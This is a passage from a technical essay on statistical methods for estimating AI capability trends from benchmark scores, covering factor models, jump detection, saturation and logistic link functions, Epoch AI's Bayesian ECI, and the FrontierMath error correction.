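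Even a well-estimated correlation doesn't show what caused it. *Trend-Cycle Decomposition*, a later reply to Morley and colleagues, points out that a negative correlation could come from lasting shocks that also disturb the cycle or from cyclical shocks that also change the trend. In AI, an example of the first would be a new method that testers take time to exploit, and an example of the second would be a temporary surge of spending that leaves developers with lasting knowledge. Explaining why progress sped up therefore requires evidence other than benchmark scores.

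### Separation without an equation for the trend

Barigozzi and Luciani's 2017 method avoids some of these assumptions by using several factors. Suppose there are two factors, *f*₁ = 0.8*τ* − 0.6*c* and *f*₂ = 0.6*τ* + 0.8*c*, where *τ* is a lasting trend and *c* is a stationary cycle. Over a long sample the trend wanders much further than the cycle, so the factors vary most in the direction the trend moves them, which here is (0.8, 0.6). An eigenanalysis of the factors' squares and cross-products gives this direction. The combination 0.8*f*₁ + 0.6*f*₂ equals *τ*, and the combination at right angles to it, −0.6*f*₁ + 0.8*f*₂, equals *c*.

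Barigozzi and Luciani estimated six factors from 103 US series covering 1960 to early 2017. Statistical criteria indicated one common trend and three kinds of common shock, which left two cycles. After removing the trend, they had five combinations of the factors and kept the two with the largest unpredictable movements as the cycles. The other three contributed almost nothing. The estimated trend accounted for most of the movement over periods longer than five years.

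The main application was the output gap, the difference between actual output and the level an economy can sustain. Central banks use it to judge whether growth will lead to inflation. Barigozzi and Luciani defined the gap as the part of output that follows the common cycles and will therefore disappear in the long run. The US Congressional Budget Office estimates the gap from an economic model of labour, capital and productivity. The two estimates were similar for most of the period, although the methods have little in common.

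Before the financial crisis, Barigozzi and Luciani's estimate of the output gap was higher than the CBO's, by an average of 2.5 percentage points between 2001 and 2005. For the end of 2007, they estimated that output was 1.3% above its sustainable level, while the CBO put it 0.7% below. They attribute the difference to the housing and credit series in their panel, which showed a boom that turned out to be temporary. The CBO's gap is tied to inflation, which was low and stable in those years. This explanation is plausible, but they wrote it ten years after the boom ended. They also cite Orphanides and van Norden, who found that revisions to the latest estimates of the gap are about as large as the gap itself.

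The benchmark model has only one factor, so this method would require a second. Hosting bugs, for example, could lower scores on long software tasks much more than scores on multiple-choice questions, and a second factor could capture that difference. The method also needs a sample long enough for the trend to dominate the cycle. If a cycle lasts two years, a panel of less than four years contains fewer than two cycles, and the leading component could easily mix the trend with the cycle.

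For the euro area, where the sample was also short, Barigozzi and colleagues relied instead on their tightly constrained random-walk trend. They concluded that slow growth since 2012 came from a lasting weakness in what the economy can produce rather than a shortage of demand. The European Commission and the International Monetary Fund had estimated more slack, so this disagreement is also about how much of the slowdown will last.

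### Looking for jumps in the residuals

An analyst who suspects a jump can examine the smoother's estimates of the trend shock and the noise for each month, as Harvey and Koopman proposed in *Diagnostic Checking of Unobserved-Components Time Series Models* (1992). Dividing each estimate by its standard deviation gives a residual that should rarely exceed 3 in size if the model is right. An unusually large trend residual suggests a level shift, and an unusually large noise residual suggests an outlier.

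For the 6-point events in the example, with variances of 1 and 2, the residuals for the month of the event are as follows:

| Readings available | Step: trend | Step: noise | Outlier: trend | Outlier: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the month of the event | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| One more month | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Whole sample | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

At first the two residuals are equal, so they show that something unusual happened but not whether it was a lasting change or a short-run jump. One more month provides most of the evidence that will ever be available. In an AI panel, however, this evidence can take longer to arrive, because the next month may have no release, or only a small AI model whose gap to the frontier is unknown.

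The residuals can also give false alarms. With two residuals in each of 44 months, up to about one panel in five would contain a residual beyond ±3 even if no jump had occurred. The smoother also spreads each event over neighbouring months, so a cluster of large residuals may come from a single event.

De Jong and Penzer's *Diagnosing Shocks in Time Series* (1998) made the search more systematic. They showed that one run of the smoother is enough to compute how significant a shock at each date would be if added to the model, so the analyst doesn't have to refit the model 44 times.

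A level shift can be added to the model with a dummy variable that is 0 before the chosen month and 1 from then on. In the example, this dummy gives an estimated step of the full 6 points, with a standard error of 1.7, and the trend no longer rises before the shift. For an outlier, the dummy is 1 only in the month of the outlier, which has the same effect on the trend as deleting that month's reading. In a factor model, the dummy belongs in the equation for the common factor, where it needs one coefficient rather than the 59 needed to give each of 59 benchmarks its own dummy.

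Dummies work best when the analyst knows the date for reasons unrelated to the scores, such as the first release of a new type of AI model. If the analyst picks the date because the scores jumped, the usual significance levels no longer apply. Dummies also have a drawback for forecasting, because absorbing a jump lowers the estimated trend-shock variance, and the model then assigns a low probability to another jump of the same kind.

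### Models that expect jumps

Heavy-tailed shocks reduce the need for dummies. Under a normal distribution, a large movement is much more likely to be spread over several months than to happen in one. If two shocks must sum to 6 standard deviations, two shocks of 3 are about 8,100 times as likely as one of 6 and one of zero. Under a Student *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same unit of scale, the single large shock is about 1.5 times as likely as the even split. The smoothed trend can then step sharply without becoming more flexible in ordinary months.

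The model tends to treat a large movement as lasting if only the trend shocks have heavy tails, and as an outlier if only the noise does. For AI it seems best to allow heavy tails in both, so that later scores determine how the movement is classified. The upper tail may also be heavier than the lower one, since large sudden gains in capability are more plausible than large sudden losses. *Asymmetric uncertainty* (2020) develops a factor model for economic data in which the spread and skewness of the shocks change over time along with the average.

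In a regime-switching model, a hidden state determines which of a few sets of parameters applies in each month. The regimes might differ in their growth rate or in the size of their shocks. The model estimates the probability of being in each regime, which is a convenient way to express doubt about an acceleration. But it also has to estimate how long regimes last from past switches. If AI progress has changed pace only once since 2023, there is only one switch to estimate from, and the analyst's assumptions will largely determine the answer.

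Score-driven models instead update their estimates using the score, which here means the derivative of the log-likelihood, not a benchmark score. It determines in which direction and how strongly an observation should move an estimate. With a normal distribution, the score is proportional to the surprise in the data. With a Student *t* distribution, it first grows with the surprise and then shrinks. For one series with five degrees of freedom, a surprise of *u* standard deviations has an influence proportional to *u*/(1 + *u*²/5). This is 0.83 for a surprise of 1, 1.11 for a surprise of 2 and 0.73 for a surprise of 6.

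This protects against outliers but makes the filter slower to recognize real jumps. Suppose a filter moves by half of this reduced surprise each month, and the level permanently rises by 6 standard deviations. After four months the estimate has risen by only 1.6, because the filter keeps discounting the large surprises. The estimate from the ordinary filter in the example would have risen by 5.6. A robust filter for AI capability would have to respond when a surprise persists, which the simplest version does not do.

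The model in *An Extended Score-Driven Dynamic Factor Model* (Artemova, van Dijk and Vladimirov, 2025) eases this trade-off by letting the current month's surprise move the factor in full and reducing only what carries over into the following month. When shocks are normally distributed, it includes the ordinary Kalman filter model as a special case, so an analyst can compare the two directly.

### What the pandemic taught

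The pandemic tested these methods on real data in 2020, when US economic series moved further within a few months than they had in decades. Artemova and colleagues describe how forecasters reacted. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia treated every observation from 2020 as missing in its index of current conditions and stopped publishing its leading indices for the states. The New York Fed suspended its forecast of current growth from September 2021 to September 2023, then resumed it with a model in which the size of the shocks changes over time and single months can be outliers.

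Artemova and colleagues then estimated a one-factor model of employment, unemployment, hours worked and income, using monthly data from 1959 to August 2025, including 2020. In the simplest specification, the Kalman filter model had a log-likelihood of −3,513. Their model reached −3,510 with normal shocks and −2,065 with Student *t* shocks, so almost all of the improvement came from the heavy tails of the Student *t* distribution. Allowing the size of the shocks to vary improved the fit further.

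The new model improves the fit more than it improves the estimate of the factor. In the paper's simulations with heavy-tailed shocks, its mean squared error for the factor was only 4% to 7% below the Kalman filter model's. When the simulated shocks were normal, the two errors were practically equal, so allowing for heavy tails does little harm when it is unnecessary. The main benefit of heavy tails in these simulations was a more accurate description of the uncertainty. The simulated data were four complete series over 500 months, though, which are far easier to work with than a benchmark panel.

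Artemova and colleagues also rebuilt a leading index from The Conference Board, a business research group. The official index had been falling since December 2021 while the economy grew, but the rebuilt one turned upwards in the second half of 2023. In the years after 2020, it reduced the typical error in forecasts of growth over the next six months by 20% to 35%. They traced the difference mainly to letting each series' own errors persist from month to month, rather than to the heavy tails. Ignoring that persistence had distorted the loadings.

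A Federal Reserve study points the same way. García-Albán and González-Astudillo (2026), in *Bells and Whistles of Nowcasting Models*, took four popular additions to a factor model and estimated all 16 combinations of them on 25 US series. They then compared the forecasts of output growth for each quarter from 2015 to 2024, with and without each addition:

| Addition | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|
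| Series may respond to the factor with a delay | Squared error 16.8% lower, and the only consistent gain on all criteria |
| Size of shocks varies over time | Better estimates of uncertainty in some periods, no consistent gain in accuracy |
| Long-run growth varies over time | Squared error 13.3% lower but very uncertain, and worse forecasts of bad outcomes |
| Adjustment for outliers | No overall gain, and worse results after the pandemic |

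The outlier adjustment did not clearly help even during the pandemic, the kind of episode it was designed for. By contrast, in *Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity*, Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella found that a model with heavy tails and varied response times substantially improved real-time forecasts. In *Nowcasting Economic Activity with Fat Tails and Outliers*, Hong (2024) found that models with outliers consistently beat standard ones. The findings may be compatible, since Antolin-Diaz and colleagues added both features together and the varied response times could account for much of their gain. García-Albán and González-Astudillo's design isolates each feature, so it is the better guide to what outlier adjustments contribute by themselves.

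However, the comparison tests how well models forecast quarterly growth, not whether they date a lasting change correctly. It also covers an episode in which output fell and then largely recovered. Deleting 2020 or discounting its extreme values does limited harm there because the fall and the rebound roughly cancel. Artemova and colleagues work with monthly changes and then add them up, and their index falls less in 2020 than the official one. If a panel of changes in AI benchmark scores contained a large gain that was not later reversed, the same discounting would permanently remove part of that gain from the estimated level.

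Changes in the size of the shocks can also be brief or lasting. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes brief increases in volatility from lasting ones, which made its forecasts much less sensitive to the pandemic data. For AI, a large gain in one month should not by itself widen forecast intervals for years afterwards. But volatility describes only the size of the shocks, so the model still needs separate trend and transitory shocks to determine whether the gain lasts.

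The euro area study's treatment of the pandemic would suit AI better than deleting the unusual data. Barigozzi and colleagues first estimated their model on data from before 2020. They then estimated the pandemic's effects as an additional common factor, active only in 2020 and 2021, together with a change in the size of the shocks. They removed these effects and estimated the model again on the full sample. They did not assign the additional factor to either sustainable output or the output gap, because they considered it unclear how far the pandemic had damaged the economy's capacity. An analyst of AI benchmarks could similarly show the most recent jump separately, and add it to the trend only once later releases show that the gain has lasted.

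## Scores near the floor and the ceiling

In a linear factor model, a smaller gain in scores means a smaller gain in capability, apart from noise. This is wrong for a saturated benchmark, because its scores can hardly rise, however fast capability grows.

### Why saturation looks like a slowdown

The size of the mistake depends on the link function, the curve that turns capability into an expected score. For the ECI, Epoch AI uses the logistic function:

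score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

*C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues chose this S-shaped curve as a smooth version of the idea that scores rise roughly in line with capability unless the benchmark is much too hard or much too easy. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, the curve is steep, because AI models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a narrow range of capability.

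Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 capability points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The next table shows a hypothetical frontier that always rises at this rate. The last column gives the growth one would estimate from ARC-AGI with a linear model if a loading of 3.2 percentage points of score per capability point fitted the scores of years 1 to 3.

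| Year | Capability | WeirdML score | ARC-AGI score | Growth inferred from ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117.4 | 9.6% | 0.3% | – |
| 1 | 131.4 | 24.6% | 5.0% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 145.4 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 14 |
| 3 | 159.4 | 75.4% | 95.0% | 14 |
| 4 | 173.4 | 90.4% | 99.7% | 1.5 |

Progress appears to accelerate sharply in year 2 and almost stop in year 4, although its pace never changes. The same error is milder on WeirdML, where a linear model fitted to the middle years would give an estimate of about 8 points of growth in year 4.

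The error arises because the loading is not constant. On the logistic curve, one more capability point raises the expected score by *α* times the score times its distance from 100%:

| Capability | Gain on ARC-AGI | Gain on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 5.3 percentage points | 2.0 percentage points |
| 150 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 160 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 174 | 0.05 | 0.7 |

Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026. At that level, even a large difference in capability would not show up on ARC-AGI. WeirdML separates AI models less sharply than ARC-AGI around 145, but more sharply from about 157 upwards.

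Adding a harder benchmark only partly corrects a linear model. Suppose the harder benchmark has the same slope as ARC-AGI and a difficulty of 173.4. In year 4 its score rises from 5% to 50%, which correctly implies growth of 14 points. If the linear model gives the two benchmarks equal weight, it estimates growth of 7.7 points. The estimate could easily be even lower, because repeated runs of an AI model near the ceiling give almost identical scores, and an analyst who sets the error variances from such runs would give most of the weight to the saturated benchmark.

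Benchmarks introduced at about the same time also tend to saturate together. Their scores flatten in the same months, and a factor model attributes such shared movement to the common trend.

Changes in the panel can also change the estimated pace. If five of ten benchmarks are in their middle range and gain 45 percentage points a year, while the other five are near the floor or ceiling and gain 5, the average gain is 25 points. If eight of the ten are in their middle range the following year, the average gain is 37 points, nearly 50% higher, even though capability is growing at the same rate.

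### The logit transform

One fix is to transform the scores before fitting the linear model. The logit of a score *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), exactly reverses the logistic curve. On the logit scale, ARC-AGI's scores for years 1 to 4 become −2.94, 0, 2.94 and 5.88, which are equally spaced. The loading is then the benchmark's slope, and the ordinary Kalman filter and smoother can be used again.

But the transform also amplifies noise near the floor and the ceiling. If a benchmark has 100 independent and equally hard questions, the sampling variance of the logit at a score of *p* is approximately 1/(100*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.04 at 50% and about 1.0 at 99%. A Kalman filter that assumes a constant error variance of 0.04 would give a score of 99% about 25 times the weight it should have. A constant variance of 1.0 would lose most of the information in the middle scores.

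Under the transform, the effect of one more correct answer on implied capability depends on the starting score. On ARC-AGI's curve, going from 50 to 51 correct answers out of 100 raises the implied capability by 0.2 points, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 3.3 points, almost three months of progress at the recent pace.

An analyst can let the variance change with the score, but calculating it from the observed score biases the estimate. If two equally capable AI models happen to score 97% and 99%, the lower score gets the smaller variance and so the larger weight, which pulls the estimate down. Calculating the variance from the expected score avoids this bias, but the expected score depends on the unknown trend, so the filter has to recompute the variance at every step.

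Perfect scores are a harder problem because the logit of 100% is infinite. They are also common near the ceiling. An AI model with a 99% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly gets all of them right in 37% of runs. The usual solution is clipping, which replaces a perfect score with one slightly below 100%. Replacing it with 99% gives a logit of 4.6, 99.9% gives 6.9 and 99.99% gives 9.2. On ARC-AGI's curve, these logits correspond to capabilities of 167, 178 and 189, so an arbitrary choice of replacement changes the estimate by up to 22 points, or about a year and a half of progress.

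A better rule makes the replacement depend on the number of questions. Statisticians often add half a correct answer and half a wrong one before taking the logit. A perfect score then has a logit of 5.3 on a benchmark with 100 questions and 7.6 on one with 1,000, which reflects the stronger evidence from the longer test. However, this rule still assigns a specific capability to a model when a perfect score only gives a lower limit on that capability.

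### Guessing floors and faulty questions

Many benchmarks have a floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%. The curve then becomes:

score = *c* + (*u* − *c*) *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *c* is the floor and *u* is the ceiling. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies the version with only a floor, which comes from educational testing, to AI tasks. At its steepest point, that version's curve has a slope of *α*(1 − *c*)/4. With a floor of 25% from guessing, this slope is a quarter smaller than with no floor, and an AI model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 62.5% instead of 50%.

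Epoch AI rescales the scores before fitting the ECI, so that guessing gives 0% and the highest attainable score becomes 100%. For example, Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the questions in Tiers 1–3 of the first version of FrontierMath, which implies a ceiling of 57%. A score of 50% then becomes 88%.

Rescaling corrects the average score but distorts the noise. An AI model that guesses on 100 four-option questions has an expected score of 25%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. After rescaling, the expected score is 0% and the standard deviation is 5.8 points. But a statistical model will usually assign almost no noise to a score near 0%, because a score cannot vary much around a true floor of zero. If the AI model guesses 31% correctly, the rescaled score is 8%, and the statistical model will attribute this luck to ability. Using the original scores and including the floor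 in the curve avoids this problem, provided that the noise depends on the original score.

The effective floor can also be lower than the guessing level. Epoch AI recorded average scores of 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b on GPQA Diamond, where guessing should give 25%. Both models often failed to answer in the required format and received no points for those questions. Better formatting would raise such scores towards 25% without any improvement in the models' scientific ability.

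The ceiling is harder to determine, because nobody knows how many questions are faulty until someone checks them. The table shows four successive AI models on a benchmark with a true ceiling of 92%. Their capabilities are evenly spaced, but the gains on the logit scale depend on the ceiling the analyst assumes.

| Assumed ceiling | Gain from 67.3% to 81.0% | Gain from 81.0% to 87.6% | Gain from 87.6% to 90.3% |
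|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 92% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 91% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

Assuming a ceiling of 100% makes progress seem to slow by more than half, while assuming a ceiling one point too low makes progress seem to accelerate. Rescaling with a guessed ceiling is therefore risky once scores are close to the ceiling.

An alternative is to estimate the ceiling along with the other parameters. A single benchmark provides little evidence about its ceiling, because scores flatten in the same way whether AI models have reached the ceiling or stopped improving. If the same models keep gaining on harder benchmarks, a ceiling is the more likely explanation. Checking the questions is better still, especially those where strong models from different developers agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong. Correcting the benchmark raises its ceiling but interrupts the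 series of scores.

The difficulty of a benchmark at the floor is similarly hard to estimate. If an AI model with a capability of 150 scores 2% on a new benchmark, the difficulty is 168.5 with a slope of 0.21 but 198.6 with a slope of 0.08. Low scores alone are not enough to tell which is right. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high because these benchmarks had few high scores. An analyst should expect substantial revisions to these estimates when AI models start to do well on the benchmarks.

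### Epoch's Bayesian method

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian method that deals with some of these problems. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presented better-justified uncertainty estimates as one of its main advantages. The method keeps the logistic curve but changes the assumed noise. If *μ* is the score that the curve predicts, Epoch AI assumes:

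score ~ Beta(*μκ*, (1 − *μ*)*κ*), where *κ* = (1 − 4*σ*ᵦ²)/(4*σ*ᵦ²)

The beta distribution covers only values between 0 and 1, so the model never predicts a score outside the possible range. Each benchmark has its own parameter *σ*ᵦ, which is the standard deviation of its scores when the expected score is 50%. At an expected score of *μ*, the standard deviation is 2*σ*ᵦ√(*μ*(1 − *μ*)). With *σ*ᵦ = 0.1, it falls from 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% to 4.4 at 95% and 1.1 at 99.7%. Random success on a limited number of independent, equally hard questions would produce the same pattern, with 100 questions matching a *σ*ᵦ of 0.05 and 25 questions matching a *σ*ᵦ of 0.1.

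The prior assumptions about capability and difficulty are deliberately weak and treat all values in a wide range as equally plausible. The method estimates from the data how much slopes and noise levels typically differ between benchmarks, which keeps the slope and noise estimates from becoming extreme for benchmarks with few scores.

Epoch AI clips all scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% because the beta distribution cannot produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%. The index includes AI models that have four scores between 10% and 90%, and it uses all their other scores too, including the clipped ones. Every capability estimate therefore uses some informative scores, but extreme scores still influence it.

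The result is a range of plausible capabilities for each AI model. Epoch AI can also use these ranges to calculate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. For AI models stronger than GPT-4, the switch changed the ECI by only about one point on average.

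### The trouble with clipping

Within days, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on the value that replaces a perfect score. This can happen because the log density of the beta distribution includes the logarithm of the score's distance from 100%. Moving a clipped score from 99.9% to 99.99% hardly changes the score but divides that distance by ten, so that logarithm changes a lot.

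As an illustration, suppose that an AI model has a perfect score on ARC-AGI and no other scores. With a slope of 0.21, a difficulty of 145.4 and *σ*ᵦ = 0.1, the most likely capability under each clipping rule is as follows:

| Value that replaces 100% | Capability according to the logit | Most likely capability under beta noise |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 167.3 | 162.7 |
| 99.9% | 178.3 | 166.5 |
| 99.99% | 189.3 | 168.8 |

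The beta distribution greatly reduces the effect of clipping but does not remove it. The capabilities in the last column still differ by about 6 points, which is five months of progress at the recent pace.

More seriously, a clipped perfect score can count as evidence against high capability. At a capability of 180, the expected score is 99.93%, and the beta distribution puts almost all its probability above the clipped score of 99.9%. In the example, the density at 99.9% is therefore about seven times as high for a capability of 166.5 as for 180. A perfect score should never favour the weaker AI model. If many benchmarks in a panel reach 100%, their clipped scores will hold down the estimated trend, and the false slowdown will return.

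The example exaggerates how far the clipping rule could change a published ECI value, because an AI model's other scores limit this effect in the full index. However, perfect scores are most common among the best AI models, which determine the frontier. Clipping can also change a benchmark's estimated slope and noise, which affects AI models that never reached 100%. The small average change when Epoch AI switched methods is only weak reassurance, because it does not show what a different clipping value would do.

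A natural solution is to model the number of correct answers instead of the percentage. If there are 100 questions and each has the same probability *p* of success, the probability of a perfect score is *p*¹⁰⁰. This is 37% when *p* is 99%, and 93% at a capability of 180 on ARC-AGI's curve. The probability of a perfect score always rises with capability, so a perfect score is evidence only against low capabilities. The beta-binomial distribution adds noise to the count to account for differences in prompts, scaffolds and other conditions. A count model requires the number of questions, and some benchmarks report scores that are not simple counts.

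Epoch AI's earlier method did not need clipping, and its *Domain-specific ECI* still uses that method to estimate capabilities in fields such as mathematics and software engineering. The method minimises the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. If the predicted score is 99% and the observed score is 100%, the squared difference is 0.0001, a hundredth of what a ten-point miss would add, so saturated scores have very little influence. If an AI model had perfect scores on every benchmark, the fit would keep improving as its estimated capability rose, and only the penalty would keep the estimate finite. Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field, partly to avoid such noisy results.

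A wrong ceiling also distorts the fit less with least squares than with a beta distribution. Suppose that the curve predicts 99.7%, but 3% of the questions are faulty and the AI model scores 97%. With *σ*ᵦ = 0.05, the beta distribution's standard deviation is 0.55 points, so the score is nearly five standard deviations below the prediction. The fit then has to lower the AI model's capability, flatten the benchmark's curve or increase its noise. With least squares and a constant standard deviation of 5 points, the same score is only about half a standard deviation below the prediction.

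Assuming that noise shrinks near the bounds is more realistic than assuming constant noise, but it makes correct floors and ceilings more important. A beta-binomial distribution with the floor and ceiling built into the curve is probably the best choice for a dynamic factor model. If the number of questions is unknown, an analyst should at least refit the model with several clipping values and check whether the recent trend changes.

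### Filters for a curved relation

A non-linear dynamic factor model keeps the equations for the common trend, its slope and each AI model's gap to the frontier, and replaces only the linear equation for the scores. The standard Kalman filter is then no longer exact, and the alternatives approximate the exact answer in different ways.

The extended Kalman filter replaces the curve with its tangent at the predicted capability. Suppose the prediction has a variance of 9 and ARC-AGI has the same noise as 100 equally hard questions. A score reduces the variance to 1.0 if the predicted capability is 150, but only to 8.2 if it is 174, where a perfect score raises the estimate by just 0.4 points. The filter therefore gives a benchmark less weight as it saturates, without anyone removing it from the panel.

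The tangent can be badly wrong if capability has jumped. Suppose the predicted capability is 135, with a variance of 16, and a new AI model scores 40% on ARC-AGI. On the logistic curve, that score corresponds to a capability of 143.5. But the curve is fairly flat at 135, where the expected score is 10%, and a straight line with that slope reaches 40% only after a large rise in capability. The filter's new estimate is therefore 148.5, higher than the 143.5 implied by the score. Its calculated standard deviation is only 1.5, so the true value would probably lie outside the interval. Drawing a new tangent at the updated estimate and repeating the calculation until it settles gives 143.0.

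A particle filter avoids tangents. It represents the uncertainty about the trend by thousands of guesses, called particles. For each month, it does the following:

1. It moves every particle forward according to the trend equation, with a random shock.
2. It calculates how likely that month's scores would be if the particle were correct.
3. It draws a new set of particles, in which those that explain the scores well appear more often.

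A particle filter works with any link function or noise distribution, including heavy-tailed shocks and gaps that are never negative. But its estimates depend on random draws. If 10,000 particles follow a normal distribution, only about 13 are more than three standard deviations above the average, so after a large jump the estimated trend depends on a handful of particles. More particles or heavier tails reduce this problem. Each additional hidden quantity makes it worse, which is another reason not to give each of the 59 benchmarks its own random walk.

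A logistic curve also makes the parameters harder to estimate. EM's small regressions no longer give the best slope and difficulty, so the computer has to search for them numerically and average over the uncertain trend. A particle filter's estimate of the likelihood varies from run to run, so it is hard to tell whether one set of parameters is really better than another. Barigozzi and Luciani's proofs for large panels assume that the scores depend linearly on the factors, so they do not cover these models.

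### Censored scores

A simpler option is to treat scores near the ceiling as censored, meaning that only a lower limit on their value is known. For example, an analyst could treat every score of 95% or more on ARC-AGI as a reading of "160 or higher". The model then calculates the probability of a reading above that limit instead of the likelihood of an exact reading.

Suppose readings above 160 are censored, the readings have a standard deviation of 4, and the prediction has a standard deviation of 3. If the prediction is 158, a censored reading raises the estimate to 159.9. If the prediction is 170, the estimate rises only to 170.1, because a result above 160 was almost certain anyway. A censored score can therefore raise an estimate that is too low without pulling down one that is already above the limit.

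Censoring high scores is safer than deleting them. If an AI model has an expected score of 95% on a 100-question benchmark and the analyst deletes every result above 95%, the remaining results average 93.5%, because the deletion removes the lucky runs. On ARC-AGI's curve, this bias equals about 1.3 capability points. Censoring avoids it by recording that the missing results were high.

Censoring discards information, because scores of 96% and 99.5% become the same observation. The difference between them could be meaningful on a benchmark with thousands of well-checked questions. Censoring suits benchmarks whose ceiling is uncertain, where small differences near the top may only reflect faulty questions. The censoring limit has to be low enough to cover the doubtful range, and the results may depend on where the analyst sets it.

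If every benchmark in a month is censored at its ceiling, the scores only set a lower limit on capability. The model then mostly continues the trend at its previous pace, and the uncertainty band widens. The estimated pace would barely change if progress accelerated, or if it slowed but capability stayed above the limit.

### Dynamic item response models

The most complete alternative uses answers to individual questions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and ability tests, gives every question its own difficulty and slope. A dynamic version also lets ability change over time. In *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo for the U.S. Supreme Court, 1953–1999*, Martin and Quinn (2002) applied a random-walk model of this kind to US Supreme Court judges, treating each case as a question and each judge's vote as the answer.

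The same idea would work for AI with one change. An AI model stays the same after its release, whereas a judge's views can drift, so the random walk describes the frontier and each AI model keeps a fixed gap to it. AI data suit the method better in one respect, because AI models from different years answer the same benchmark questions, which connects the years directly. The Court normally decides each case only once, so Martin and Quinn had to connect terms through judges who served in successive ones.

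Results for individual questions also tell us more than the total score does near the top of a benchmark's range. If an AI model gets 97 of 100 questions right, the estimate of its capability should depend partly on which three it missed. Missing three very hard questions suggests high capability, whereas missing three easy ones suggests carelessness or formatting errors. A question that weak AI models answer correctly more often than strong ones do probably has a faulty answer key.

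A model of individual questions would also fix a weakness in how existing indices weight the data. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence in their method, although the underlying answers would be the same. The split would make no difference in such a model, as long as it does not assign the two halves separate errors.

The main obstacle is that many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions, which is why Ho and colleagues used average scores. Restricting the panel to benchmarks with such results would leave fewer fields and fewer links between periods. A mixed model could use individual answers where they exist and beta-binomial totals elsewhere, but no published AI index appears to combine such a model with a random-walk trend. The analysis of METR's tasks comes close, but it uses a smooth trend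 instead of a random walk.

Computation is a smaller obstacle. Bayesian software usually fits such models by drawing many random samples of all the unknowns, which is slow when the unknowns are strongly correlated. Epoch AI found that its static model needed about 12,000 draws in each of several parallel runs, because an AI model's capability is hard to separate from the difficulty and slope of the benchmarks it took. A short pilot run to measure these correlations reduced the main run to 1,000 draws. A moving trend would add 44 correlated monthly values, which is few compared with the 264 capabilities Epoch AI already estimates. Estimating a separate difficulty for each question would add thousands of unknowns.

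The variance of the trend shocks would be as hard to estimate as in the linear model. Martin and Quinn set it in advance, even though they had nearly half a century of votes. For AI, the choice of variance has the greatest effect when most benchmarks are saturated, because it determines how far the trend can bend. All these models also measure capability on the logistic curve's scale, where equal steps need not represent equal amounts of progress.

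## Changes that affect a single benchmark

Every link function, straight or curved, assumes that the same capability leads to the same expected score whenever someone runs the benchmark. This assumption fails if the benchmark's makers correct its questions, if answers leak or if testers give AI models better tools. A factor model that doesn't account for the change will attribute part of the resulting shift in scores to capability.

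### The correction of FrontierMath

Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 42% of the problems had errors, and the changelog confirms this figure (147 of 350). Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five, so 43% were faulty. In Tier 4, which consists of 50 research-level problems, it corrected 12 and removed seven, so 38% were faulty. The ECI assumes 40% for Tier 4, which would fit if all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 that Epoch keeps private.

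When FrontierMath first came out, Epoch estimated that 7% of its problems were faulty, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the final count after human review was even higher.

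An analyst who had trusted the 7% estimate would have set the ceiling for Tiers 1–3 at 93% instead of 57%. Rescaling would then have turned a score of 50% into 54% instead of 88%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.1, that difference is 18 capability points, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

Epoch AI reports that AI models rank similarly on the new version but all score higher. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, gives Tier 4 scores on both versions for two AI systems. The middle column is the old score divided by 60%, which assumes that neither system got a faulty problem right.

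| AI system | Old version | Old version, rescaled | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 59% | 72.5% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 80% | 75.6% |

Rescaling removes most of the difference for both systems. The remaining gaps have opposite signs, and chance could explain them, since each new score has an error of about 7 points. The test conditions may also have differed. For example, Google's system ran on the old version without the computing limits applied to other AI models.

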